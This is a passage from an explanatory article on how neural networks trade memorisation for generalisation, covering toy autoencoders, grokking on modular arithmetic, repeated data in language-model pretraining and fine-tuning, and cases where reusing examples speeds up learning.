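The bracket has to be 1 when $i = j$, and zero or negative otherwise. If the corners lie at distance $r$ from the centre, this requires $r^2 = 1 + \beta$ and $r^2\cos(2\pi/T) \le \beta$, which together give

$$r^2 \ge \frac{1}{1-\cos(2\pi/T)}$$

The smallest possible $r^2$ is 1.4 for five examples, 5.2 for ten and 507 for a hundred. With enough numerical precision the training loss can be zero for any number of such examples, but the weights have to grow quickly.

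When $T$ was large, the model instead placed five of the 10,000 features at the corners of a pentagon and mostly ignored the rest. This solution works equally well on new and training inputs, but not very well on either. Five features carry on average 0.05% of an input's squared length, so the test loss stays close to 1, the loss from always outputting zeros.

In the first account of these results, models memorised datasets of up to about 1,000 examples and learned features from datasets of more than about 10,000. In between, the plots were messy and the researchers couldn't tell what the models were doing. The test loss also rose and then fell in this range as the dataset grew. This is a case of double descent, in which the test loss falls, rises and falls again as the dataset, the model or the training time grows.

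Adam Jermyn, then an independent researcher, replicated the experiment and found the same three regimes, although the bump reached a test loss of about 5,000 instead of 1.01. When Jermyn varied how often features occur, models started to learn them once each had appeared about ten times in the dataset, which takes 10,000 examples in the original setup.

### A regime that was an optimisation failure

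In July 2023, Anthropic published a correction after training new models with a variety of learning rates. Anthropic found that the memorising solution has the lower training loss up to about 500,000 examples, and the feature solution has the lower loss beyond that. The unexplained middle regime was an artefact of training that had failed to find the best solution, which is hard to find when the narrow layer has only two dimensions.

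The memorising solution also changes as the dataset grows. From around 1,000 examples, too many overlap for the model to store each one exactly, so it begins to store clusters of examples that share features. These clusters are somewhere between individual examples and features, but the final switch to storing features is still abrupt. At about 500,000 examples, the slope of the lowest achievable training loss jumps.

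The correction also changes how to interpret the models that did learn features. Between about 10,000 and 500,000 examples, their training loss was higher than a memorising model could have reached, so a better optimiser might have made them generalise worse. Jermyn's threshold of ten appearances therefore seems to describe when this training procedure finds features, not when features fit the training data better than memorising does. Features seem to become the better fit only at about 500,000 examples, when each has appeared about 500 times.

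Optimisation failure can therefore look like a distinct regime of learning, with its own range of dataset sizes and its own bump in the test loss. Changing the learning rate revealed the problem. Averaging over several random datasets had not, and neither had the replication, probably because it followed the same training recipe. In May 2023, Anthropic described a second likely case, in which stored examples sometimes settled on two circles of different sizes instead of one. The researchers attributed this to a quirk of optimisation in two dimensions. If the training loss of a solution can be calculated by hand, as it can for the polygon, comparing it with the loss the model reached is an easy way to check for optimisation failure.

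### Generalising long after fitting the training set

In the autoencoder experiments, the dataset's size determined which solution the model ended with, but in grokking a single model moves from one solution to the other during training. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported this in *Grokking*, using small transformers that learned tables of operations such as division modulo 97. When they trained on half of the division table and tested on the rest, training accuracy was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps, but test accuracy hardly rose above chance before step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to match it. The test loss rose from about step 100 to step 100,000 and then fell again, which is double descent over training time.

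Grokking is only visible when some examples are withheld from training. Training on the whole table would leave no unseen pairs to test the model on, as with the sequences of length 4 in an earlier section.

Nanda and colleagues worked out what happens inside a one-layer transformer that trains on 30% of the addition table modulo 113. The finished model turns each number $a$ into angles $2\pi k a/113$ for a few values of $k$. It then combines the angles of $a$ and $b$, and gives each possible answer $c$ a logit roughly proportional to a sum of terms

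$$\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

Every term reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer. A single term would barely separate the right answer from the next best, which scores 0.998, but the model used five values of $k$, and the wrong answers that score close to 1 are different for each.

Because the researchers knew the algorithm, they could follow its growth while the training and test loss were both flat. They removed the five frequencies from the model's outputs and measured the training loss again. If the model relied only on memorised answers, this would make little difference. For the first 1,400 epochs, this altered loss fell along with the ordinary training loss, so the model was memorising. From then until about epoch 9,400 it rose, so the model was relying more and more on the algorithm for its correct answers on the training pairs. The test loss dropped only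 after that, as the model shed what it had memorised.

Nanda and colleagues base their explanation on weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at every step. Memorising more pairs takes larger weights, whereas the algorithm needs weights of the same size however many pairs there are. Once the algorithm works, the model can drop the memorised answers and keep its low training loss with smaller weights. In their experiments, models never grokked without weight decay or another form of regularisation. This can't be the whole explanation, because Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their run of a million steps. Nanda and colleagues suggest that instabilities in the optimiser may have a similar effect in such runs.

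### How much data makes the delay disappear?

With enough of the table in the training set, the test loss falls together with the training loss and there is no grokking. With too little, the model never generalises. Nanda and colleagues found the following for addition with three different moduli:

| Modulus | Share of pairs in training | Approximate number of pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | 30% | 840 | Grokking, but only with stronger weight decay |
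| 113 | 10% or 20% | 1,280 or 2,550 | No generalisation in 40,000 epochs |
| 113 | 30% to 50% | 3,830 to 6,380 | Grokking |
| 113 | 60% or more | 7,660 or more | Immediate generalisation |
| 401 | 5% or 10% | 8,040 or 16,080 | No generalisation |
| 401 | 20% or 30% | 32,160 or 48,240 | Immediate generalisation |

So neither the share nor the number of pairs has a fixed threshold. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) proves that, in a simplified network, about $M \log M$ of the $M^2$ pairs are enough to learn features that generalise, and its experiments match. The required share should then be proportional to $(\log M)/M$, which is 2.8 times smaller for $M = 401$ than for $M = 113$. If the threshold for 113 lies between 20% and 30%, the one for 401 should lie between about 7% and 11%. This barely overlaps with the 10% to 20% range in the table,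 but the theory leaves out much of what a transformer does.

Just above the threshold, slightly less data can greatly delay generalisation. When Power and colleagues trained on 25% to 30% of a table of permutations, each percentage-point reduction in data increased the median time to generalise by 40% to 50%. At that rate, a five-point reduction would make it five to eight times as long. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, Kataria (2026) fitted a power law to 384 configurations of a simpler network, covering a wider range of settings. Doubling the data made generalisation about four times faster, while doubling the network's width made it only about 1.2 times faster.

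The upper limit, where the delay disappears, also depends on the model. Song and Ye always trained on half of the table and compared how long a model takes to learn modular division with how long it takes to memorise an equivalent amount of random labels. Small models learned the rule before they could memorise the answers, so they generalised without delay, even when they had enough capacity to store the whole training set. Larger models memorised faster and therefore grokked. A larger modulus gives the model more to memorise, and extrapolating the two times suggested that no model size would grok consistently above a modulus of about 168. At moduli of 197 and 199, no size they tried showed a delay in all ten of its runs.

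This dependence on settings may explain why reports of the limit differ. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) trains on 20% of the addition table modulo 97 and calls such a small share critical, because models given more data generalise without the delay. But Power and colleagues saw their longest delay at 50%, with the same modulus and a different operation.

Single runs near the threshold are also unreliable. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) trained a transformer with about 12,000 parameters on tasks such as $ab + cd$ modulo $M$, where the four inputs are digits. When trained on 10% of the 10,000 possible inputs, the model learned the task modulo 7 in all three runs but failed modulo 10 in all five. When trained on 40%, it succeeded modulo 10 in all five. Changing only the number of processor threads, which alters the order of additions and hence the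 rounding errors, reversed the outcome in 49 of 300 pairs of runs, without a detectable change in the overall success rate. Ootani counts any run that reaches 70% test accuracy as grokking, however short the delay. In the addition runs that Ootani plots, training accuracy was never far ahead of test accuracy, so these results are better evidence of whether a model generalises than of how late it does so.

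According to earlier work summarised in *When Data Falls Short* (2025), a model that has grokked can go back to memorising if it is trained further on a dataset below the critical size. This fits the weight-decay account, since storing a few answers may take smaller weights than running the algorithm.

### A small share of repeated text

Language models usually train on mostly new text with some repeats mixed in. Hernandez, Brown and colleagues studied this mixture in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022) by training models on 100 billion tokens each. In the main experiments, 90% of the tokens were new, and the other 10% came from a small subset repeated many times. They measured test loss on held-out text without repeats.

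The damage was greatest at an intermediate number of repeats. For a model with 800 million parameters, repeating 0.1% of the data 100 times was worst, raising the test loss to about that of a model half the size. Repeating a larger subset a few times or a tiny one thousands of times did much less harm. The researchers suggest that the model can't memorise the large subset and needs little capacity to memorise the tiny one, but can memorise a subset of intermediate size by using a large part of its capacity.

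A rough calculation shows why training would push a model into this. The 800-million-parameter model normally has a loss of about 2.0 nats per token, and a model half its size has about 2.2. If the larger model memorises the repeated tenth perfectly and does as badly as the smaller one on everything else, its average training loss is

$$0.9 \times 2.2 + 0.1 \times 0 = 1.98$$

This is slightly lower than 2.0, so training favours memorisation, and the running training loss would look slightly better than in a healthy run even though the test loss is 0.2 nats worse. Averaging the running loss separately over the new tokens would reveal the problem.

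The repeats did disproportionate harm to the models' ability to copy text, a skill that doesn't depend on what the text is about. Hernandez and colleagues tested this with the first paragraph of a *Harry Potter* novel, copied 11 times in a row. When repeats made up 3% of the training tokens and the repeat count was the most harmful one, models did as badly on this test as models a third of their size. On ordinary test text, the same repeats reduced their effective size by at most 15%.

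One-layer attention-only models copy using skip-trigrams, so the damage is visible in single predictions. If "Potters" has already appeared as the tokens "Pot" and "ters", a useful skip-trigram is [ters]…[Pot] → [ters]. At the last three appearances of "Potters" in the paragraph, a model trained only on new text gave "ters" a probability above 97%. A model whose training text was 10% repeats gave it less than 4%. Hernandez and colleagues couldn't show how memorised text displaces copying inside the slightly larger two-layer models. They also didn't test whether weight decay or other regularisation might reduce the damage.

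*Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) confirms the main pattern. Repeated documents again made up 10% of the tokens, and the loss was worst at an intermediate repeat count. Larger models tended to be hurt most when a larger subset was repeated fewer times. In the worst case at the largest scale, the model did only as well as one trained without repeats using about two thirds of the computing power.

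### How many epochs can pretraining tolerate?

Developers who run short of text may have to repeat all of it. The standard figures for how well this works come from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023). According to the summary in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), repeating text for up to about four epochs works almost as well as training on new text, worthwhile gains continue to roughly 16 epochs, and gains end at 40.

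The simplest formula of this kind discounts each repeat by a constant factor $\delta$. If the dataset has $n$ tokens, endless repetition is worth

$$n(1 + \delta + \delta^2 + \dots) = \frac{n}{1-\delta}$$

fresh tokens. With $\delta = 0.8$, for instance, no number of epochs could be worth more than five times the dataset. Under this formula, extra epochs become useless but never harmful. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports that they do become harmful, because the loss started to rise when the researchers repeated a dataset too often.

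In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) measured the effects of repetition directly by training models with 23 to 361 million parameters on web text for up to 16 epochs. They compared these runs with a single epoch on the same text and with equally long runs on new text. Tokens in a second epoch were worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as new ones. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of new tokens after four or five epochs when a model trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs at 300 tokens per parameter. About a quarter of the repeated runs for which they had the comparison ended with a higher test loss than a single epoch on the same text. Formulas that discount repeated tokens cannot account for this.

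Compared with new text, the extra test loss followed a simple rule. For a model with $N$ parameters that goes through $U$ distinct tokens $R$ times, it was about

$$0.02\, z^{1.07} \text{ bits per byte}, \qquad z = \frac{(R-1)\,N}{U}$$

Suppose a model with 300 million parameters trains for four epochs. With 1.5 billion distinct tokens, $z$ is 0.6 and the extra loss is about 0.012. With 0.5 billion, $z$ is 1.8 and the extra loss is about 0.038.

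The rule explains why studies disagreed about whether larger models tolerate less repetition. If every model is trained on the same text, $z$ grows with model size. On a billion distinct tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about four for one with two billion. When Chai and Xiong increased the amount of distinct web text in proportion to model size, the best number stayed near four. The old figure of four epochs came from models with roughly 20 training tokens per parameter, for which the rule predicts an extra loss of only about 0.01.

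The order of repeats also matters. When the models trained on each portion of the text several times in a row before moving on, the test loss was up to 0.46 bits per byte higher than when they made the same number of complete passes through the text. Yet the gap between the test loss and the loss on the training text almost vanished, perhaps because training on later portions overwrote what the models had learned from earlier ones.

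Results conflict on which kinds of text tolerate the most repetition. Chai and Xiong trained small models on one source at a time and found that repetition raised test loss more on predictable text. After 16 epochs on computer code, the test loss was 0.16 bits per byte above its minimum, but on books it hadn't risen. In *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026), however, which repeats one high-quality dataset per run, datasets with a lower loss generally supported more repeats. The two setups differ in several ways, and neither result shows which difference explains the conflict.

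All these limits depend on the training method. Chai and Xiong used no weight decay or dropout, and expect that regularisation would change their figures. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, estimate that randomly masking tokens during training is equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much distinct text. Chai and Xiong also tried splitting the text into different tokens on each pass, so that the model rarely trained on exactly the same sequence twice. Going from four epochs to 16 then raised the test loss by 0.054 bits per byte, compared with 0.218 without the varied splitting. At four epochs or fewer, the varied splitting made the model slightly worse.

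## Does repeating examples ever speed up learning?

Repeating examples can speed up learning, even when the supply of new ones is unlimited. Researchers have found this mainly in algorithmic tasks where a network makes almost no progress at first, and in fine-tuning language models on worked solutions. This is consistent with the earlier points about fresh data, because the running training loss on fresh data estimates the test loss however slowly the network learns.

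### Fresh data as the ideal

Nakkiran and colleagues proposed a way to split up test error that treats training on fresh data as the ideal. The usual split adds the generalisation gap to the training error. When a network fits its training set perfectly, the gap is the whole test error, so this split explains nothing. Their Deep Bootstrap framework uses a different one:

$$\text{Test}(f_t) = \text{Test}(f_t^{\text{fresh}}) + \big[\text{Test}(f_t) - \text{Test}(f_t^{\text{fresh}})\big]$$

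Here $f_t$ is the network after $t$ steps on a stored set, and $f_t^{\text{fresh}}$ is the same network after $t$ steps on new examples. The bracketed term is called the bootstrap error, after a statistical method that resamples one dataset instead of collecting new ones. If this error is small, a network that learns quickly from unlimited data will also generalise well from a limited set.

In the experiment described in the first section, one copy of each network trained repeatedly on 50,000 images and the other trained on 5 million new ones. Nakkiran and colleagues compared the copies by soft error, which is 1 minus the probability that a network gives to the right label. On test images, the soft errors stayed close until the first copy had fitted its training images, with a training error below 1%. Across 500 randomly chosen architectures, the two copies' final soft errors were often within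 3% of each other. Once the first copy has fitted its images, it hardly changes, while the second can keep improving. Larger training sets take longer to fit, so networks that repeat them match those trained on fresh data for longer.

In this framework, some architectures generalise better because they learn faster from fresh data. A convolutional network and a fully connected one both fitted the 50,000 images almost perfectly, but the convolutional network did much better on test images. It also learned much faster from fresh data, and each network's test curve was nearly identical whether it trained on repeated or fresh images.

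The agreement doesn't extend to test loss, which diverged drastically even though test error, which counts wrong answers, stayed fairly close. A network that keeps training on images it has already fitted becomes extremely confident, even when it is wrong. Suppose two networks are almost certain of the right label on 90% of images. On the other 10%, one gives the right label a probability of 0.1 and the other gives it 0.0001. Their soft errors are about 0.09 and 0.10, but their average losses are about 0.23 and 0.92 nats.

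The bootstrap error was also larger for small stored sets and without data augmentation. In a linear regression with 1,000 inputs and 20 stored examples, fresh data worked far better than reusing the stored examples. In all these cases, reuse does harm or makes little difference. In some algorithmic tasks, though, the bootstrap error is negative, which means that reusing examples gives a lower test error than training on fresh data.

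### Tasks that models learned only from repeated data

In *Emergent properties with repeated examples*, Charton and Kempe (2024) trained transformers with 35 million parameters to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers between 1 and a million. A billion random draws from the 10¹² possible pairs contain only about 500,000 accidental repeats, so almost every generated example was new. They scored each model by how many of the divisors from 1 to 100 it could predict. After about a billion training examples, models trained on fresh data predicted 27 correctly on average. Models trained on 25 million pairs, each used about 42 times, predicted 62. Models trained on only a million pairs overfitted and stopped at 21.

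The difference was greater when the models had to multiply two such numbers and give the remainder after division by 67. Each run used 600 million training examples in total.

| Distinct examples | Average uses of each | Models that reached 99% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 600 | 0 of 5 |
| 5 million | 120 | 0 of 5 |
| 10 million | 60 | 0 of 5 |
| 25 million | 24 | 6 of 25 |
| 50 million | 12 | 7 of 25 |
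| 100 million | 6 | 0 of 30 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0 of 30 |

The models trained on fresh data always answered 0, which is right about 3% of the time. Extending their training to 2 billion examples didn't help, but by that point 5 of 19 models trained repeatedly on a fixed set of 100 million examples had learned the task.

A small repeated set can also help when the rest of the data is fresh. Charton and Kempe drew a quarter of the training examples from a fixed random set of 50,000 pairs and generated the rest anew. In a run of 600 million examples, each pair in the set appeared about 3,000 times, or once in every 200,000 examples. The models learned 67 divisors on average, compared with 25 on fresh data alone. For multiplication, 58% of models reached 99% accuracy with a repeated set of 2.5 million examples.

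Choosing easy or unusual pairs to repeat brought little or no improvement over choosing them at random. But the models failed to learn when each batch contained only repeated or only new examples. Charton and Kempe don't explain how such rare repeats can have so large an effect. Their main experiments used a single learning rate, so a better one might have helped the runs on fresh data.

### Parity with a sixty-fourth of the inputs

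In *Less Data, Faster Training*, Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in simpler tasks, tuning the learning rate for each setup. One task was sparse parity, the earlier problem of multiplying a few unknown bits. Each input had 20 bits, six of which mattered, so there were 2²⁰ possible inputs, or about a million. They trained one small two-layer network on all of these inputs at every step, and another on a fixed random sample of 2¹⁴, or 16,384. Training on the full set follows the exact gradient of the population loss, which fresh batches only estimate.

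The network trained on the sample learned the task in 1,500 steps. The other needed more than 2,000. Liu and colleagues describe this as a 100-fold saving in compute, which they measure as the number of examples processed, including repeats. At exactly 2,000 steps, the ratio is

$$\frac{2{,}000 \times 2^{20}}{1{,}500 \times 2^{14}} \approx 85$$

A ratio of 100 would require about 2,340 steps, which is consistent with "more than 2,000". But a factor of 64 comes from the size of the sample alone. A step on 16,384 fresh examples would take just as little compute, so this factor is not evidence that repetition helps. The evidence is that training on the sample took fewer steps. The network trained on the sample also learned faster when both networks used small batches of equal size, where every step takes the same compute.

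### Can reuse extract more from each example?

One explanation comes from the theory of statistical queries. A statistical-query learner chooses a function $\phi$ of the input $x$ and target $y$, and receives the average $\mathbb{E}[\phi(x,y)]$ to within some tolerance $\tau$, rather than seeing individual examples. Correlational queries are limited to averages of the form $\mathbb{E}[\phi(x)\,y]$.

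Gradient descent on the squared loss seems to make only correlational queries. Apart from a constant factor, the gradient for a model $f_w$ is

$$-\mathbb{E}[\,y\,\nabla_w f_w(x)\,] + \mathbb{E}[\,f_w(x)\,\nabla_w f_w(x)\,]$$

and the second term doesn't involve the target. Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*, showed that two steps on the same batch can escape this restriction. Lee, Oko and colleagues (2024), in *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit*, illustrate the effect with a single unit whose output is $\sigma(w \cdot x)$. If the weights start at zero and we keep only the part of the gradient that contains the target, the first step moves them to $\eta\,\sigma'(0)\,y\,x$. A second step on the same example adds

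$$\eta\, y\, \sigma'\big(\eta\,\sigma'(0)\,\|x\|^2\, y\big)\, x$$

The target now also appears inside $\sigma'$, so the update depends on higher powers of the target. If the second step used a new example, the target inside $\sigma'$ would come from the first example and add no information about the new one.

Higher powers help when the target itself is uncorrelated with what the network has to find. Suppose the input is a long list of independent, normally distributed numbers, and the target is $y = z^3 - 3z$, where $z = \theta \cdot x$ is the input's component along an unknown direction $\theta$ of length 1. This is an example of a single-index model. The moments of the normal distribution give

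$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,z\,] = 3 - 3 = 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\,y^3 z\,] = 945 - 945 + 405 - 81 = 324$$

A step that uses only $y$ therefore gets no average push towards $\theta$ from this starting point, whereas one that also uses $y^3$ does.

Dandi and colleagues simulated this target with 5,000 inputs and batches of 15,000 examples. The network began to align with $\theta$ after two steps on the same batch, but learned nothing when each step used a new batch. If the target is the same for $z$ and $-z$, no function of $y$ correlates with $z$, and they proved that reusing a batch doesn't help within a fixed number of steps. Lee and colleagues extended the positive result to all polynomial targets, using a variant of gradient descent that reuses batches. The number of examples it needs grows in proportion to the number of inputs $d$, apart from logarithmic factors. Earlier guarantees for the cubic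 target with ordinary single-pass training required about $d^2$ examples.

This explanation can't account for the parity result. Both of Liu and colleagues' networks reused all their examples at every step, so both had the same access to higher powers. In parity, the target is also always +1 or −1, and any query can be rewritten as

$$\phi(x,y) = \frac{\phi(x,1)+\phi(x,-1)}{2} + y\,\frac{\phi(x,1)-\phi(x,-1)}{2}$$

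The first term ignores the target and the second is correlational, so more general queries reveal nothing further about it.

### Less noise or biased inputs?

Lower gradient noise can't explain the speedup in the parity experiment, because each network used its whole dataset at every step and so had no noise between steps. It may contribute to the speedup in small-batch training, where repeating examples makes successive gradients more alike, which usually allows faster progress.

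A small sample might also make the task easier by chance. In 16,384 random inputs, the average of each bit typically differs from zero by about 1/128. When bits are biased in this way, single bits can correlate slightly with the parity and reveal which bits matter. With six relevant bits, however, this clue has a strength of order $(1/128)^6$, or about 2 × 10⁻¹³.

Liu and colleagues tested this possibility in two ways. First, they balanced the small sample so that every bit averaged exactly zero, overall and for each target value, and the network learned just as fast. Then they generated fresh data with the same biases as a small sample. This sped up learning somewhat, but to match the speed of the small set, the biases had to be as strong as those in a sample of about 32 examples.

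### How chance correlations can help a layer grow

Liu and colleagues' own explanation concerns the balance between layers. They analyse a single unit that has to learn the product of two bits, $y = x_1x_2$, from $d$ bits:

$$f(x) = \tfrac12\, a\,(w \cdot x)^2$$

The weights $w$ have to pick out the two relevant bits, and $a$ is the output weight. Training rewards agreement between $f(x)$ and $y$. Each step changes $w$ in proportion to $a$, which starts close to zero, so the unit learns almost nothing about the bits until $a$ has grown. Each step also adds $\tfrac{\eta}{2}q$ to $a$, where

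$$q = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N y_i\,(w\cdot x_i)^2$$

Over all possible inputs, $q$ equals $2w_1w_2$, which is of order $1/d$ for random weights of total length 1. In a sample of $N$ examples, chance correlations typically make $q$ of order $1/\sqrt N$. With $d = 100$ and $N = 400$, $q$ is about 0.05 instead of 0.01, so $a$ grows roughly five times as fast. These correlations don't reliably show which bits matter, but they help because they persist from step to step. With a new batch at each step, they would mostly cancel out.

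For samples of between $d$ and $d^2$ examples, Liu and colleagues proved that training first on the sample and then on the whole population takes at most about $(Nd)^{1/4}$ steps, apart from logarithmic factors, with at least a constant probability. Their bound for training on the whole population from the start is about $\sqrt m$ steps, where $m$ is the network's width. The theorem matches the experiments only loosely. The bounds favour starting with the sample most clearly when $m$ is far larger than $d^2$, but in the experiments the speedup was greatest in narrow networks. The sample of 16,384 is also much larger than $d^2 = 20^2$, though with six relevant bits the population signal should be far weaker, so chance correlations would have more room to help.

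### Random labels and layer-wise learning rates

If the explanation is right, a small set should help even when its labels are wrong. Liu and colleagues tested this by training networks on a small set with random labels before switching to the large set with the true ones. On parity, the speedup was similar to that from true labels. The second layer's weights also grew faster relative to the first layer's, by about as much as with true labels. For a transformer learning modular addition, the whole run was faster when the first fifth of training used random labels than when all of it used fresh, correctly labelled data. Random labels can't teach the rule, so in these runs the first phase must have helped by changing the state of the weights.

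If the balance between layers is the cause, adjusting it directly should speed up learning on the large set. In two-layer networks, giving the first layer a much higher learning rate than the second greatly reduced the difference on parity. Starting with smaller weights in the first layer and larger ones in the later layers could eliminate it. However, Liu and colleagues had to search many combinations to find suitable values, while training on the small set worked well over a much wider range. This suggests that repetition partly substitutes for tuning. Repetition can still be useful, but a speedup over badly scaled training on fresh data doesn't mean that fresh data is inherently slower.

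Transformers fit the explanation less well. Raising the learning rate or the initial size of the query and key matrices reduced the difference. On parity, fresh data worked best when these matrices started at eight times their usual size, which makes the initial attention scores 64 times as large. Normalising the queries and keys nearly closed the difference on parity but made learning worse on two other tasks.

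AdamW, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter, should compensate for badly scaled layers. In simple networks it did remove the advantage of repeated data, but all the transformers used it and still learned faster from repeated data. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their account doesn't fully explain this. The gap matters because Charton and Kempe also used transformers and a similar optimiser. Layer growth also doesn't obviously explain why repeated and new examples had to share batches in Charton and Kempe's experiments, since Liu and colleagues got speedups from using them in separate phases.

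### Repeating worked solutions

In reasoning fine-tuning, developers train an already capable language model on long worked solutions. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues, 2026) varied how often the solutions were repeated while keeping the total at 51,200 updates of one solution each. Olmo3-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, scored 12 to 26 percentage points higher on competition mathematics and science questions after 128 passes through 400 solutions than after one pass through 51,200. The learning rate had been chosen to work best for the single pass, so the comparison didn't put that run at a disadvantage.

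Much of the improvement came from the model reaching an answer more often. After a single pass over the training examples, it often kept reasoning until it reached the length limit and never gave an answer. The results on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, were as follows:

| Training | Finished responses | Right among finished responses | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51,200 solutions, once | 30.8% | 43.0% | 13.3% |
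| 12,800 solutions, 4 times | 61.6% | 45.7% | 28.2% |
| 3,200 solutions, 16 times | 98.6% | 40.6% | 40.0% |

The model may have finished the easier questions first, so the middle column isn't a perfect comparison, but it gives no sign that repetition improved the reasoning itself on this test. Solutions with wrong final answers also worked about as well as correct ones, which would make sense if the model was mainly learning how to lay out and conclude a solution. Kopiczko and colleagues leave the cause open. Liu and colleagues cite the result as another case of the same phenomenon, but they tested their explanation only on synthetic tasks.

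The loss on held-out solutions rose as accuracy improved, so stopping at the minimum loss would have ended training too early. Accuracy levelled off once the model could predict nearly every token of its training solutions. Beyond that, more repetition made little difference to Olmo3-7B but harmed a smaller model, Qwen3-4B. Qwen3-4B's average score peaked at 29.1% with eight passes and fell to 12.4% with 128.

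*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) supports the main result with a 14-billion-parameter model. In 640 steps with equal batch sizes, eight passes through 2,500 examples beat one pass through 20,000. Eight passes through all 20,000, with batches eight times as large, did better still, so new examples still helped when there was enough compute to repeat them.

Repetition can also cause damage that appears only later. Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, trained one copy of a model on 579 solutions about eight times each and another on 4,480 solutions once. Both then solved about 95% of the test problems. After one pass of ordinary instruction tuning, the first copy fell to 86.0%, while the second stayed at 94.8%. A third copy, trained on the same 579 problems equally often but with a different solution each time, lost no accuracy. The harm therefore came from repeating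 the same text, not from having few problems. In a harsher test, the first copy fell to 59.3%, but five updates on solutions to new problems were enough to restore nearly all of the lost accuracy.

### When to switch to new data

Liu and colleagues found larger speedups on harder tasks and in deeper networks. They expect no speedup in linear regression, where a second pass can reduce the number of examples needed but hasn't been shown to reduce the number of training steps. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2026), for instance, measures how much larger a dataset would have to be for one pass to match several passes over the original. Liu and colleagues also don't expect to see a speedup on most web text, which already contains many duplicates and has less clear structure. Heavy repetition of text usually raises the test loss, as described in the previous section.

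Repeating a small set of examples can speed up early learning, but the set may not be enough to finish the task. On single-index models, networks that stayed on the small set learned faster at first but ended with a higher test loss. Liu and colleagues therefore switched to a set at least eight times as large, or to fresh data, after the first 100 steps. For transformers learning parity, they used six stored sets of increasing size. The smallest had 0.1% as many examples as the fresh-data run used in total, and the network went through it 100 times. The largest had 10%, and the network went through it four times. An automatic schedule that moved to the next set when training accuracy reached 75%, or after 50 passes, worked about as well.

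In the last phase, the network has to unlearn any chance patterns it picked up from the small set, so it needs enough new examples to represent the whole distribution. The learning rate may also matter. In *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, repetition began to hurt language models after fewer repeats when the learning rate started to fall earlier, possibly because small steps let them fit repeated text more closely. If so, it makes sense to repeat examples early and save new ones for the end, when the learning rate is usually lowest.

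If the last phase uses fresh data, the running training loss may jump at the switch because the network had already trained on the repeated examples. The size of the jump shows how much of the network's apparent progress was specific to those examples.
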